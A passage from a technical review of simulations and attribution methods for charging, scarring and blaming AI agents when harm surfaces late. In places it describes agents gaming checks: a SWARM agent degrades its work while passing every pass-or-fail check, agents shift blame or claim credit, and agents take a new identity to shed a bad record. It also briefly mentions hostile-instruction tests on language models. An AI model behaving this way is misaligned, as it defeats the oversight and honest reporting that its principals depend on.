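They conclude that full internalisation makes the system unsustainable at this level of harm, and that charging alone doesn't make agents safer. The results support a narrower conclusion. In every row, welfare is within 0.1 of the line 262.1 − 329.7ρ, which suggests that the agents made the same deals at every value of ρ. The charge was subtracted from their payoffs afterwards, so it couldn't affect what they did.

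The result is nearly automatic with such agents, because toxicity depends only on which deals take place and how good they are, and scripts that ignore costs keep both fixed. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents record charges without adapting to them, and they attribute the collapse in welfare to this.

The total is also negative because the payoff equation applies to both sides, so at ρ = 1 each side is apparently charged for the whole harm. At the average p of 0.685, a baseline deal creates a surplus of 1.055 and does harm of 0.63. Subtracting the harm once leaves 0.425, so a typical deal is still worth making, but subtracting it twice leaves −0.205. The total charge equals the harm at ρ = 0.5, where each side is charged for half and welfare is 97.

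The starting figure of 262 is also misleading, because at ρ = 0 welfare leaves out the harm to outsiders. If the deals are the same in every row, the harm is too, and counting it once would put welfare at about 97 throughout. The charges would only change who bears the loss. SWARM's web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, reports a symptom of the same problem. Populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. The page calls this a "measurement artifact", and it disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

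### When agents can refuse a deal

The charge could have worked if agents had compared it with what they stood to gain. Ignoring taxes, transfers and reputation, an agent with half of the baseline surplus gains from a deal only if

(3p − 1)/2 > 2ρ(1 − p).

Without a charge, agents gain from any deal with p above 0.33. At ρ = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.60, where a deal's surplus equals its harm, so agents would accept exactly the deals that do more good than harm. At ρ = 1 it rises to 0.71, and agents would refuse some of these deals, including the opportunistic deal with p = 0.64.

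In a companion simulation built with Mesa, a toolkit for agent-based models, Aiersilan and Savitt let the acceptance threshold adapt. At ρ = 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed threshold. They also report that welfare recovered when learning agents could improve their work after a rejection. These results are better evidence that a market can work with charges, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the charge. Toxicity counts only accepted deals, so a stricter threshold lowers it by definition, and might do so even without a charge.

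### Taxes, audits and suspensions

Simulations with scripted agents can still show whether a rule keeps harmful agents out. SWARM suspends an agent when its recent toxicity exceeds a limit. Toxicity was lowest (0.300) when the limit was 0.35. A stricter limit of 0.20 raised toxicity to 0.335 and cut welfare from 108 to 38. Looser limits gave toxicity of about 0.33 and welfare of 144 to 147. The rule could affect the quality of deals by changing who took part, even though no agent responded to the threat of suspension.

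Random audits had almost no effect on toxicity, which stayed between 0.298 and 0.300 as the share of audited deals rose from zero to half. Aiersilan and Savitt consider whether deterrence had already reached its limit or the penalties were too small. A simpler explanation is that no penalty can deter an agent that follows a fixed script.

Raising the transaction tax from zero to 30% reduced welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. The paper calls the tax a pure loss. However, the payoff equation subtracts the tax from the agents without crediting the revenue to anyone, so some of that loss may be money a real platform would keep. SWARM also includes deposits, but none of the five tests varied them.

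In their most quoted comparison, between strict governance and no governance, toxicity was 0.300 in both cases and welfare was 40% lower under the strict rules. But the strict scenario also added an adversarial agent and a second opportunistic one, and made bad deals more harmful, with h at 3 instead of 2. Equal toxicity under these harsher conditions could mean that the rules worked. The single-rule tests are more informative because they change one setting at a time.

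The scenario with threshold dancers shows what a fixed limit can miss. It had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, 355, but its toxicity of 0.353 failed the project's safety criteria in every run. In a separate case study, one agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 deals and still passed every pass-or-fail check. The averages based on p detected its decline because the four signals recorded the drop in the quality of its work as it happened.

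Aiersilan and Savitt also connected language models to the simulator. GPT-4o mini refused about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive agents. Hostile instructions to Claude 3.5 models produced no statistically reliable change in any of 19 comparisons over 54 episodes. The tests were small, used models that are old by 2026, and did not vary ρ or λ.

### Harm confined to the deal

SWARM's main limit for modelling long-term harm is that it calculates harm within the deal that causes it. The charge (1 − p)h applies immediately and depends only on signals from that deal. SWARM has no D to vary, because no harm is discovered later. No stock of harm carries over to the next step, and one bad deal does not make another agent's later deals worse.

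In the earlier pricing example, the charge for a lasting unit of harm was nearly ten times the damage it did in one step. A SWARM user could imitate that by raising h, but the simulation would still charge the agent the whole amount when it acts, while it is certain to be present. Late discovery, departed agents and uncertain attribution would not affect the result. The decay test has the same gap, because it measures how well a fading reputation reflects prompt evidence, but not what happens when the evidence arrives after the reputation has recovered. Simulations of delayed cascades with a second, slower record address part of this gap.

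### A learning agent and accumulating pollution

Alongside the theory of learned payments, Helou simulated an agent that does change its conduct, in a small world where harm accumulates. The agent moves along a line towards a goal and cares only about reaching it quickly. At each step it can take a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slow one that pollutes moderately, or a detour that is worse for the agent but removes pollution. Pollution carries over from step to step and lowers the reward of a second party, the principal, at every step and again at the end.

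The agent uses Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method. It keeps a table that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the situation it is now in. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks one at random to check whether another is better.

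Without payments, the agent learned to take the fast action nearly every time, and pollution built up. Helou then had the principal pay a fixed subsidy for each detour, set to offset what the agent lost by taking it. The agent learned to take detours early in each episode, pollution at the end fell, and average welfare rose. Welfare here includes both parties, so the payments cancel out and the gain comes from the change in the agent's behavior.

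The subsidy worked even though the agent never learned that pollution does harm. The agent received the subsidy when it took a detour, so it only had to learn that detours had become cheaper. The designer had already linked the detour to the later damage. In the coding case, a client could likewise pay extra for wider tests when the code is delivered, provided the client knew that wider tests would help and could check that the agent had run them.

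A fixed subsidy must be set carefully. If a detour costs the agent 1 and pays 1.5, the agent earns 0.5 each time and may put off reaching the goal to collect more, even when no pollution is left to remove. Helou tested one subsidy with one agent and presents the results as graphs. The experiment did not test Helou's method for finding the right payments. It shows that a well-chosen payment can redirect a learning agent when harm persists, but the victim made the payments and could see the agent's actions.

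### Intertemporal social dilemmas

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied the difficulty of learning from late harm. They define an intertemporal social dilemma as a situation in which a selfish choice gives an individual the best return over a short enough horizon, but the group does worse in the long run if everyone makes it. At DeepMind, they built two video games of this kind for five learning agents.

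In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a river and slows apple growth until none grow, so some agents must leave the orchard to clean the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples around it has a 5% chance of regrowth per step, which means an average wait of 20 steps. With one apple nearby, the average wait is 200 steps, and with none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode. An agent that picks the last apple in an area earns 1 immediately, but all five agents lose the apples that would have grown there.

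Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues say this is partly because it is difficult to connect an act with a consequence that arrives much later. The learning algorithm itself has to make this attribution. This problem is separate from discounting, because an agent may not connect a loss with its own act, however large the loss is.

Their remedy was to change the rewards. Each agent's reward falls when its recent earnings differ from those of the others:

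reward = own apples − (α/4) × total shortfall − (β/4) × total lead.

The shortfall adds up how far the agent is behind each of the other four, and the lead adds up how far it is ahead. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best, if one agent has recent earnings of 10 and the others have 2 each, the leader loses 0.4 and each of the others loses 10. Recent earnings are a running total multiplied by a fixed factor at every step, much like the totals in a fading score. Fading suits this comparison because it is meant to detect a current advantage, not record old damage.

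In Cleanup, penalising agents for earning more than others worked. Two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, and the group collected far more apples, but most of the population needed the altered reward, because otherwise the agents without it exploited those that had it. In Harvest, penalising agents for earning less than others worked better. Agents could fine one another, which took 1 from the reward of the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target's. A single agent with the altered reward was enough to make the others harvest sustainably, but each fine reduced the group's total reward by the equivalent of 51 apples.

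Hughes and colleagues then delayed the extra penalty, and the benefit disappeared. The agents still received the penalty, but too late to learn which conduct to avoid. This is direct evidence that the timing of a penalty matters for learning as well as for discounting, though it comes from 2018 algorithms in two games.

The method depends on selfish conduct bringing an immediate, visible advantage. An agent that strips an area of apples is immediately ahead of the others. The coding agent, however, earned the same fee for a faulty script as it would have for a sound one, so comparing earnings would show at most what it saved on tests. If the fault was an honest mistake that saved nothing, there would be no advantage to detect.

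Later work has tried payments between agents that keep their selfish goals. According to Helou's review, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) used contracts to reduce conflict in the Coin Game, another social dilemma for learning agents. Scheid and colleagues (2024) found that, without property rights, two learning agents may be unable to reach the best joint outcome because neither accounts for its effect on the other, and that suitable transfers can restore that outcome. In 2025, Scheid and colleagues extended the approach to agents linked in a tree, where local payments made one step at a time can steer the whole group to the best joint action. Such payments can prevent late harm only if someone knows which action to pay for while the agent can still choose it.

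## Simulations that add a slower memory of damage

Even if nobody foresaw a fault, agents can choose how long to remember it once it surfaces. Some models supplement the trust score with a second record that holds only damage and fades slowly or not at all.

Newer successes dilute a late failure in an ordinary score, but they don't dilute a scar, because successes aren't included in it. Suppose clients subtract the scar from the score before they choose whom to hire, and the wrong dates add 0.3 to the coding agent's scar at step 50. Clients then treat the agent's score of 0.917 as 0.617. If the scar decays by a factor of 0.99 per step, half of the penalty remains 69 steps later.

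People also seem to remember some breaches for longer than others. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), a laboratory study, found that trust damaged by untrustworthy acts could recover once people saw a consistent series of trustworthy ones. When the same acts came with deception, trust did not fully recover during the experiment, even after a promise, an apology and consistent good conduct. A promise to change sped up recovery, but it helped less after deception. The result supports a lasting mark only for deception, and none of the three models below records whether the agent deceived anyone. If the coding agent's operator made an honest mistake, the study is a reason to let its standing recover.

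### Damage that slows recovery

Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. Each organisation keeps two numbers between 0 and 1 about its partner: trust T and accumulated damage R. Pant and Yu call R "reputation damage", but each organisation keeps its own private record of it.

A signal s compares the partner's conduct with what was expected. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the partner does better than expected. At their typical settings, the rules are:

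- after good conduct, T rises by 0.1 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R)
- after bad conduct, T falls by 0.3 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5 × dependence)
- after bad conduct, R also rises by 0.6 × |s| × (1 − R)
- in every period, R loses 3% of its value

Dependence runs from 0 to 1 and makes trust fall faster when an organisation relies heavily on its partner. This example sets it to 0 to keep the arithmetic simple. If trust (T) starts at 0.9 and damage (R) at 0, one breach of the worst kind lowers trust to 0.63 and raises damage to 0.6. With the best possible conduct afterwards, trust takes 23 periods to return to 0.9, compared with 13 if damage played no part.

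In Pant and Yu's equations, 1 − R slows the growth of trust but does not limit how high it can go, although they describe it as a ceiling. Even if R stayed at 0.6 permanently, trust would keep rising towards 1, at 40% of the normal speed. One of their charts does use a ceiling, 1 − 0.6R, but it does not appear in the equations. A designer who copied the equations would therefore build a more forgiving system than the one in the chart.

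The model also records serious failures and catastrophes almost identically, although the scar they leave can last longer than an ordinary bad mark. The signal is the hyperbolic tangent of the gap between actual and expected conduct, a function that levels off quickly as the gap grows. A breach three units below expectations gives a signal of −0.995, and one a thousand units below gives −1.

### What the parameter sweep shows

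Pant and Yu tried five values for each of seven parameters, or 78,125 combinations. They report that trust fell a median of three times as fast as it rose, and they present this as an emergent property of the model. But they calculated the ratio by dividing the rate at which trust falls by the rate at which it rises, and they had chosen both rates. The middle values were 0.30 and 0.10, so their choices guaranteed a median of 3.

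The two sets of results on recovery conflict with each other. For a selection of settings, a chart shows trust recovering to 30–40% of its earlier level after 10 periods and often to 60–80% after 100. Across the full sweep, the median after 35 periods is 111% and the lowest value is 79%. Trust cannot fall during good conduct in this model, so both sets can be correct only if they measure recovery differently. The higher figures fit the equations better, which put trust at 107% of its earlier level after 35 periods in the example above.

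The table showing how each parameter affects recovery also has problems. It gives a correlation of exactly zero between severity of damage and recovery, although more severe damage slows recovery in the equations. Perhaps every run in that test started with the same damage. The rates of rising and falling have correlations with recovery of 0.817 and −0.817. The sweep varied the parameters independently, so the squares of the correlations cannot add up to more than 1, but these two alone add up to 1.33. At least some of the printed figures must be wrong. The rules are still usable, but the sweep adds little evidence for them.

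Pant and Yu also applied the model to the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan from 1999 to 2025. In their simulation, trust rises close to 1 during the years of close cooperation and drops to 0.15 within four periods of the crisis that followed the 2018 arrest of the alliance's leader, Carlos Ghosn. After 23 periods of renewed cooperation, it reaches 0.45. They scored the model's match with the alliance's history at 49 out of 60.

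This is an illustration more than a test, because nobody had measured trust between the companies and there was no data to compare with the simulated values. Pant and Yu chose the level of cooperation in each phase from accounts of what had happened, and they chose a high rate of trust loss partly because trust had collapsed in 2018. They say that the model explains a known history and did not predict it. The partial recovery also depends on where the simulation stops. If both companies carried on as in the last phase, the printed equations would bring trust back to 0.95 in roughly 40 more periods. A true ceiling of 1 − 0.6R would keep it below 0.95 for about 120 periods after the crisis.

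### Damage that drags trust down

A scar can also lower the level that trust reaches, however good the latest evidence is. Amouzgar (2026), in *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress*, a single-author preprint by a former head of payments at a bank, uses a scar of this kind to study what customers do after card payments fail. Each customer's scar grows by a fixed amount, between 0.05 and 0.2, after a failed or unclear payment. At every step the old scar is first multiplied by a decay factor between 0.9 and 0.99, and it can never exceed 1. Trust then follows

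trust(t+1) = a × trust(t) + (1 − a) × latest experience − b × scar(t),

where a sets how slowly trust changes and b how strongly the scar drags it down. If every payment now succeeds, the latest experience counts as 1. With the scar held at C, trust settles at 1 − bC/(1 − a). For a = 0.9, b = 0.05 and C = 0.5, that is 0.75. Amouzgar's list of parameters gives no value for b, so 0.05 is only an example. As the scar fades, the level rises, which gives the moving ceiling that Pant and Yu's equations lack.

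Small changes in the decay factor greatly affect how much damage accumulates. If each failure adds 0.1 to the scar, a decay factor of 0.99 keeps the average scar near 0.5 when failures occur on one step in twenty. With a factor of 0.9, failures would have to occur on every second step to keep it there. Both factors are within Amouzgar's range.

Distrust can also reinforce itself in this model, because a customer who stops using the card loses more trust at every step, even without a new failure. When a customer makes no payment, the model uses their current trust as the latest experience. The first two terms then add up to the old level of trust, and the scar term subtracts b × scar from it. With b = 0.05, an initial scar of 0.5 and a scar decay factor of 0.99, these reductions would add up to 2.5 over time, more than enough to take trust from 1 to 0.

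Customers also respond to rumour, which combines warning notices in shops with the share of their contacts who avoid cards. They can withdraw money from the bank only if they are avoiding cards themselves and both scar and rumour are high. Amouzgar sketches a proof that, for some outages, withdrawals peak after payments have started to recover.

Withdrawals that depend on the scar can increase while the service improves, because new failures can add more to the scar than fading removes. For a customer who pays at every step, with a decay factor of 0.95 and an increment of 0.1 per failure, the average scar reaches about 0.64 after ten steps in which 80% of payments fail. If the failure rate then halves to 40% for another ten steps, the average scar still rises to about 0.70.

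In every run that Amouzgar examined, withdrawals peaked during the recovery. This delay persisted across twelve random seeds. Letting customers use instant transfers when cards failed lowered the peak share of customers avoiding cards by one or two percentage points, but did not reliably reduce total withdrawals. Amouzgar did not fit the model to any real outage, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

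Long memory is part of the problem in this model, because customers keep avoiding the service after engineers have repaired it, and their withdrawals put pressure on the bank. Amouzgar recommends reassurance and clear explanations to make scars and rumours fade faster. Scars could cause similar damage in a network of software agents if many clients abandoned a repaired service at once and overloaded its competitors.

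### Steering activity away from damaged places

*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a platform use a scar, or slow memory of damage, to change where activity can spread rather than to change anyone's trust. The method, RAPO, is meant for platforms that control exposure or routing, such as services that recommend content. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and one entry in its reference list is still a placeholder marked "TODO".

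The platform divides its world into places, which in the experiments are nodes in a network, and keeps two numbers for each. The trace G fades quickly. The scar H grows when the trace is above a threshold and, in the main version, never shrinks. With the printed settings,

G(t+1) = 0.9 × G(t) + 0.5 × harm × share of blame

H(t+1) = H(t) + 0.05 × max(0, G(t) − 0.3).

The platform then multiplies the probability of moving to each place by e^(−G − 2H), subject to a minimum, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose activity is equally likely to spread to either of two places, both traces are 0, and one place has a scar of 1 while the other has none. The platform multiplies the scarred place's probability by e^(−2), or 0.135, and after rescaling it falls from 50% to 12%.

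These scars belong to places, not to the agents that caused the harm. In the coding case, a platform that marked the shared database would send fewer scripts there, including good ones. The coding agent would keep a clean record and could take its faulty script elsewhere. Marking the database protects its users from a repeat, but it can cut them off from useful work. A designer who wanted to build a reputation system from the same equations would have to define each agent, or each agent at each kind of task, as a place.

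### The replay test

Hiremath's experiment examines whether a system repeats a delayed harm after the penalty for it has faded, which simulations of immediate harm cannot test. A stimulus activates some nodes in a random network, and each active node may activate its neighbours. Between 15% and 25% of the nodes are sensitive. The harm at any step is 0.1 for each sensitive node that was active 50 steps earlier, up to a maximum of 1. The platform assigns that harm in equal shares to those same nodes, so the test supplies the correct delay and the correct nodes to blame.

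A learning agent chooses an aggressive, moderate or conservative way of seeding the activity. After training, Hiremath froze the agent's decision rule and ran three phases. The stimulus was active for 500 steps and absent for the next 200. Hiremath then reset the agent's memory and the visible state of the network, keeping only the platform's records, and reintroduced the same stimulus for another 500 steps.

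If activity stops with the stimulus, the last harm from the first phase can arrive about 50 steps into the quiet period. The trace then fades for 150 steps, to less than a millionth of its value, so any lasting protection at the start of the second run must come from the scar.

The table gives average results on networks of 250 nodes. The peak ratio is the largest number of active nodes in the second run divided by the largest number in the first. Return is the agent's reward in the second run, relative to that of an agent trained on reward alone.

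| Method | Peak ratio | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Agent with its own memory, erased before the second run | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Agent that sees the trace and scar, no steering | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Blocking actions that a forecast finds risky | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| RAPO | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| RAPO with steering switched off in the second run | 0.91 | 0.82 |

With RAPO, the second cascade peaked at a third of the first. Blocking risky actions reduced reward by as much as RAPO did, but the second cascade still peaked at 78% of the first. When Hiremath switched off the steering for the second run and left the agent and the scars unchanged, most of the cascade returned. This is good evidence that steering caused the reduction in this simulation.

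The loss of reward is harder to explain. Hiremath attributes it to the steering, but return stayed at 0.82 when the steering was off. The agent trained under RAPO may have learned to behave more cautiously, or the printed figure may be wrong. Either way, the table doesn't show that steering itself reduces the reward by 18%.

### Why the impossibility theorem is nearly a definition

Hiremath also proves that the second cascade must match the first, on average, if the platform always responds to the same visible state and action in the same way. Both runs start from the same state, with the same stimulus, the same frozen decision rule and an empty memory, so the agent's first action has the same probabilities in both. By assumption the platform's response does too, and so does every later state and action.

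The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its conditions. The test erases everything that could differ between the runs except the platform's records, and the theorem assumes that those records have no effect. The agent with its own memory was bound to score about 1, because Hiremath erased that memory. In practice, a client could keep its notes and refuse to hire the same agent again, which the theorem does not rule out. Hiremath acknowledges that a lasting change in the agent's actions would also prevent a repeat.

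The agent that saw the trace and scar is a more informative control. The platform kept both numbers through the quiet period, so this agent could have seeded the network more cautiously the second time. Hiremath treats its ratio of 0.98 as a prediction of the theorem, but the theorem does not cover an agent whose inputs still reflect the history. The finding is real but limited, because the agent had only three broad strategies, while the platform could lower the probability of reaching each damaged node separately. An agent that could avoid particular nodes might have done much better.

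### Harm spread too thinly to leave a scar

The printed settings appear to make RAPO insensitive to wide cascades. If the same n sensitive nodes are active at every step, each receives 1/n of the blame, and its trace settles where the 10% fading equals the new harm. For n of 10 or more, total harm is at its maximum of 1, so the trace settles at 0.5 × (1/n)/0.1, or 5/n. This is below the 0.3 threshold when n exceeds 16. Hiremath does not give this calculation, which follows from the printed settings alone.

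| Sensitive nodes active | Trace settles at | Scar added per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.0058 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.0006 |
| 17 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0 |

Even if the number of active sensitive nodes varies, no node's trace can cross the threshold as long as that number never falls below 17. A network of 250 nodes has roughly 38 to 62 sensitive ones, so a cascade that kept half of them active would leave no scar. Hiremath reports that scars did build up in the experiment, so either the cascades kept fewer than 17 sensitive nodes active for long stretches, or the experiment used different settings from the printed ones.

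This happens because the threshold and the total blame are both fixed. Splitting one unit of harm among more nodes leaves less for each, although a wide cascade does more damage than a narrow one. The cap on harm adds to the problem, because ten active nodes count as much as fifty. A designer could lower the threshold as the number of nodes grows, or assign each node its own harm instead of a share of a capped total. At the published rates, a node assigned 0.1 at every step would have a trace of 0.5 no matter how many others were active.

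### False reports and unrewarded reform

Hiremath warns that lasting scars can entrench mistakes when the measure of harm is biased or noisy, and offers the threshold as one safeguard. Lowering the threshold to catch thinly spread harm would also let more false reports leave scars.

If scars are permanent, even rare errors add up. Suppose each report of harm adds 0.1 to an agent's scar. A careful agent receives a false report on one job in 1,000, and a careless one receives a true report on one job in 100. After 5,000 jobs the careful agent has an average scar of 0.5, which the careless agent reaches after 500. Clients that compared scars would mistake long service for bad conduct. Dividing the scar by the number of jobs would correct this but bring back the dilution that the scar was meant to avoid.

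Errors are also hard to discover once a scar has taken effect. An agent that nobody hires cannot show that it works well, and a place the platform avoids produces little new evidence. Scars also strengthen the incentive to lie, since a competitor that gets one false report accepted benefits for as long as the scar lasts. Hiremath suggests requiring several signals before a scar grows, limiting how much harm can be added at once, and keeping logs so that people can review and reverse a decision. The main results include no runs with false reports, so they do not show how well these safeguards work.

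A permanent scar removes much of the reward for reform for an agent that really did cause harm. If an agent's share of work were proportional to RAPO's weight e^(−2H), a first scar of 1 would reduce its work by 86%. Once the scar reached 2, another full point would remove less than 2% of the original amount, because the agent would have so little work left. It would then have almost no reason to pay for better tests and a strong reason to adopt a new name, which would restore its full weight immediately.

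### Letting scars fade

In response, Hiremath proposes a version in which the platform multiplies the scar by a factor between 0.95 and 0.999 at every step. In the replay test, the second cascade peaked at 0.38 of the first, only slightly worse than with permanent scars. Hiremath does not say which factor produced that result, and factors within this range produce very different systems. The table assumes 150 steps between the last late harm and the second run.

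| Scar's decay factor | Half-life | Share left at the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 steps | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 86% |

With a factor of 0.95, the scar would have vanished before the stimulus returned, so the good result almost certainly came from a factor much closer to 1. A factor of 0.99 would erase the scar just as completely over a gap of 2,000 steps.

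Fading removes the unfairness to long-serving agents. With a fading factor of 0.99, the careful agent's average scar settles at 0.01 and the careless agent's at 0.1, however long they have worked. But a false report scars an agent for exactly as long as a true one of the same size. At 0.999, a wrongly scarred agent waits about 2,300 steps for the scar to fall to a tenth of its original size. As with bad reputations in SWARM, only time reduces the scar, so an agent that reforms waits as long as one that stops working. Pant and Yu's damage record and Amouzgar's scar fade in the same way.

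Slow fading therefore reduces the harm a scar does when it is wrong, but also loses some protection when it is right. It suits a platform whose operators expect conditions to change and have no better information. Where they can see repairs, they could reduce the scar as the damage shrinks, for example as the maintainers correct the wrong dates, and cancel it when a review finds the report false. None of the three models includes either rule. Both rules would need a record of which damage each part of the scar represents and who was held responsible for it.

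## Tracing a late harm to the act that caused it

Scars, charges and bad ratings all have to be recorded against a specific agent, and the later a harm appears, the more acts could have caused it. If one agent acts per step, 50 acts have followed the delivery of the date script by the time the wrong dates appear.

### What a log can settle

Tracing a late harm requires at least a log of when each act happened, who acted, on whose instruction, and which data the agent read and wrote. With such a log, an investigator can trace a wrong date on the billing agent's invoice back to a record in the shared database, then to the script that wrote the record, and then to the coding agent that delivered the script at step 0. If no entry shows which script wrote the record, the investigator can't trace the error past the database.

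A log narrows down the acts that could have caused a harm but doesn't show which one did. In the coding case, the log would include the client's tests and the database operator's permission as well as the script. Agents may also have reasons to hide part of the record. Oren (2023) points out in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* that an agent may claim credit for a success without saying who did the work, and blame a subcontractor for a failure. A log that the platform writes is harder to distort, though in the coding case it would have to cover three firms.

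### Spreading blame over recent acts

Eligibility traces, a method from reinforcement learning, need only a list of who acted when. Each act starts with a trace of 1, which shrinks by a fixed factor f at every step. When a penalty arrives, the learner divides it among all past acts in proportion to their current traces, so an act k steps old has a weight of f^k.

This works badly for the date script. With f = 0.9 and one act per step, the delivery receives about 0.05% of the blame, while the ten most recent acts share 65%. Slower fading helps little, because even with no fading the delivery is one of 51 acts and receives 2%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that inspect only the last few steps of a failed run.

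Eligibility traces work for learning because a learner repeats similar situations thousands of times. Over those repetitions, an act that regularly comes before the penalty accumulates blame, while unrelated acts receive it only by chance. When a late fault happens only once, averaging can't separate its cause from the unrelated acts that came before it.

### Splitting one harm among three agents

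Suppose a harm of 12 occurs only if agent A skips a check and either B or C makes an error. A skips the check, B and C both make errors, and the harm occurs.

Under the simplest counterfactual test, the but-for test, an act is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. There would have been no harm if A had run the check, so A is a cause. B and C are not, because either error alone would have done the damage. The test therefore assigns all 12 to A. If the system had no check, neither B nor C would be a but-for cause, and the test would assign the harm to nobody although both erred.

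Shapley shares, a method from game theory, avoid this. The method adds the three failures one at a time, assigns the whole harm to the failure that completes the conditions for it, and averages the results over every possible order. In the order A, B, C, the harm begins with B, and in A, C, B it begins with C. In the other four orders it begins with A. A's share is therefore 12 × 4/6 = 8, and B and C get 2 each. An equal split, which RAPO uses among damaged places, would give each agent 4.

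Chockler and Halpern proposed another measure, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other acts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's own act. A's degree is 1. B and C each have a degree of 1/2, because the outcome would depend on one's error only if the other's were removed. Scaled to a total of 12, the charges to A, B and C are 6, 3 and 3.

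If each agent starts with ten good outcomes, no bad ones and no fading, its beta trust score is 11/12, or 0.917. If each unit of harm then counts as one bad outcome, the score becomes 11/(12 + the agent's charge). The last row assumes that A failed at step 0, B at step 20 and C at step 40, and that the harm arrived at step 50.

| Rule | Charges to A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
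| But-for test | 12, 0, 0 | 0.458 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Shapley shares | 8, 2, 2 | 0.550 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Degree of responsibility, scaled | 6, 3, 3 | 0.611 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Equal split | 4, 4, 4 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Eligibility traces, f = 0.9 | 0.2, 1.3, 10.6 | 0.905 | 0.828 | 0.488 |

The but-for test gives B and C perfect records even though both made errors. The traces make C look by far the worst, although its error changed nothing on its own.

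The best rule depends on the purpose. A client that wants to predict errors could ignore the split and record one failure for each agent, since each failed once. For deterrence, the size of each agent's charge matters. If the check costs 10 and B and C will err anyway, running it is worthwhile because it prevents a harm of 12. An agent would skip the check if it expected a Shapley charge of 8, but would run it if it expected the but-for charge of 12. However, the but-for charge gives B and C no reason to take more care.

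Shapley shares also require more judgements, because the investigator must decide whether the harm would have occurred under every combination of failures. There are eight combinations for three agents and more than a million for 20. Randomly sampling the orders in which failures are added reduces the work but gives only an estimate.

### When agents react to one another

In the three-agent case, the failures are independent. In practice, agents respond to what others have done, so changing one act may change later ones. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem in a model where each agent acts on only a partial view of the world. To test whether an act caused the harm, they replay the run with the same random draws but a different act, and let the later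 agents respond.

In one example of the difficulty, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. A widely used definition by Halpern and Pearl counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because it allows a comparison in which the poison stays and the antidote goes. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. The same mistake could arise with software agents if agent B skips a test because it sees that agent A has already run it. An investigator who assumed that B would have skipped the test anyway would give A too much credit.

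Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of causation that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They compared it with older definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, with 12 actions in each game. In most games, at least two actions violated the paper's conditions under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and at least three did under the but-for test. Correcting for this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

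Their methods also prevent an agent from lowering its own responsibility by repeating its mistake. If an agent writes the same wrong date into three files, and any one of them is enough to cause the harm, all three acts must change to prevent it. A method that counts acts would therefore give each a responsibility of only a third.

This approach is still limited when agents behave at random, as language models usually do, because several causal models may fit the observed behaviour equally well but imply different outcomes had an agent acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore had to choose one class of model for their experiment. Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) is a follow-up aimed at reducing that computation.

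### Blame along a chain of delegation

An agent that accepts a job may pass it to another, which may pass it on again. In an example from *Sub-delegation and Trust* (Burnett and Oren, 2012), Alice asks Bob to book a hotel, Bob asks Charlie, and Charlie asks Debbie, who books a bad one. Most trust models would lower only Alice's trust in Bob. Burnett and Oren suggest that her trust in Bob should fall least and her trust in Debbie most.

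The simulations compared six ways to weight the change in trust: evenly, all on the first agent, all on the last, rising along the chain, falling along the chain, and at full strength for everyone. Falling weights and full weights appeared to produce the highest overall benefit. On a plain reading, falling weights change trust in Bob most and trust in Debbie least. This is the reverse of what the hotel example suggests, and the abstract does not discuss the conflict. One possible reason is that Alice chooses only Bob, so both his skill at choosing subcontractors and Debbie's skill at booking hotels matter to her.

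Full weights are easy to exploit. A group could pass a job around among its members before handing it to a reliable outsider, and every member would gain as much trust as if it had done the job alone. With falling weights, each extra link reduces the trust every agent gains. However, the simulated agents could see the whole chain. Burnett and Oren left partly hidden chains to future work.

Oren later showed why a single score for Bob may mislead Alice even when the blame is accurate. Suppose agent b can pass work to d or e, while agent c can pass it only to f. If b's first job goes to d and fails, and c's goes to f and succeeds, a client will start to prefer c. But e, which nobody has tried, may be better than f. Oren's remedy records results for the agent that did the work and judges b by the agents it could use next. In simulations, this consistently improved Thompson sampling, which chooses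 agents by drawing at random from the range of plausible success rates. The remedy made one of the other three methods worse, because that method spent too long trying alternatives. Oren also assumed that every agent can see the whole network and that each job simply succeeds or fails.

### How accurately language models find the culprit

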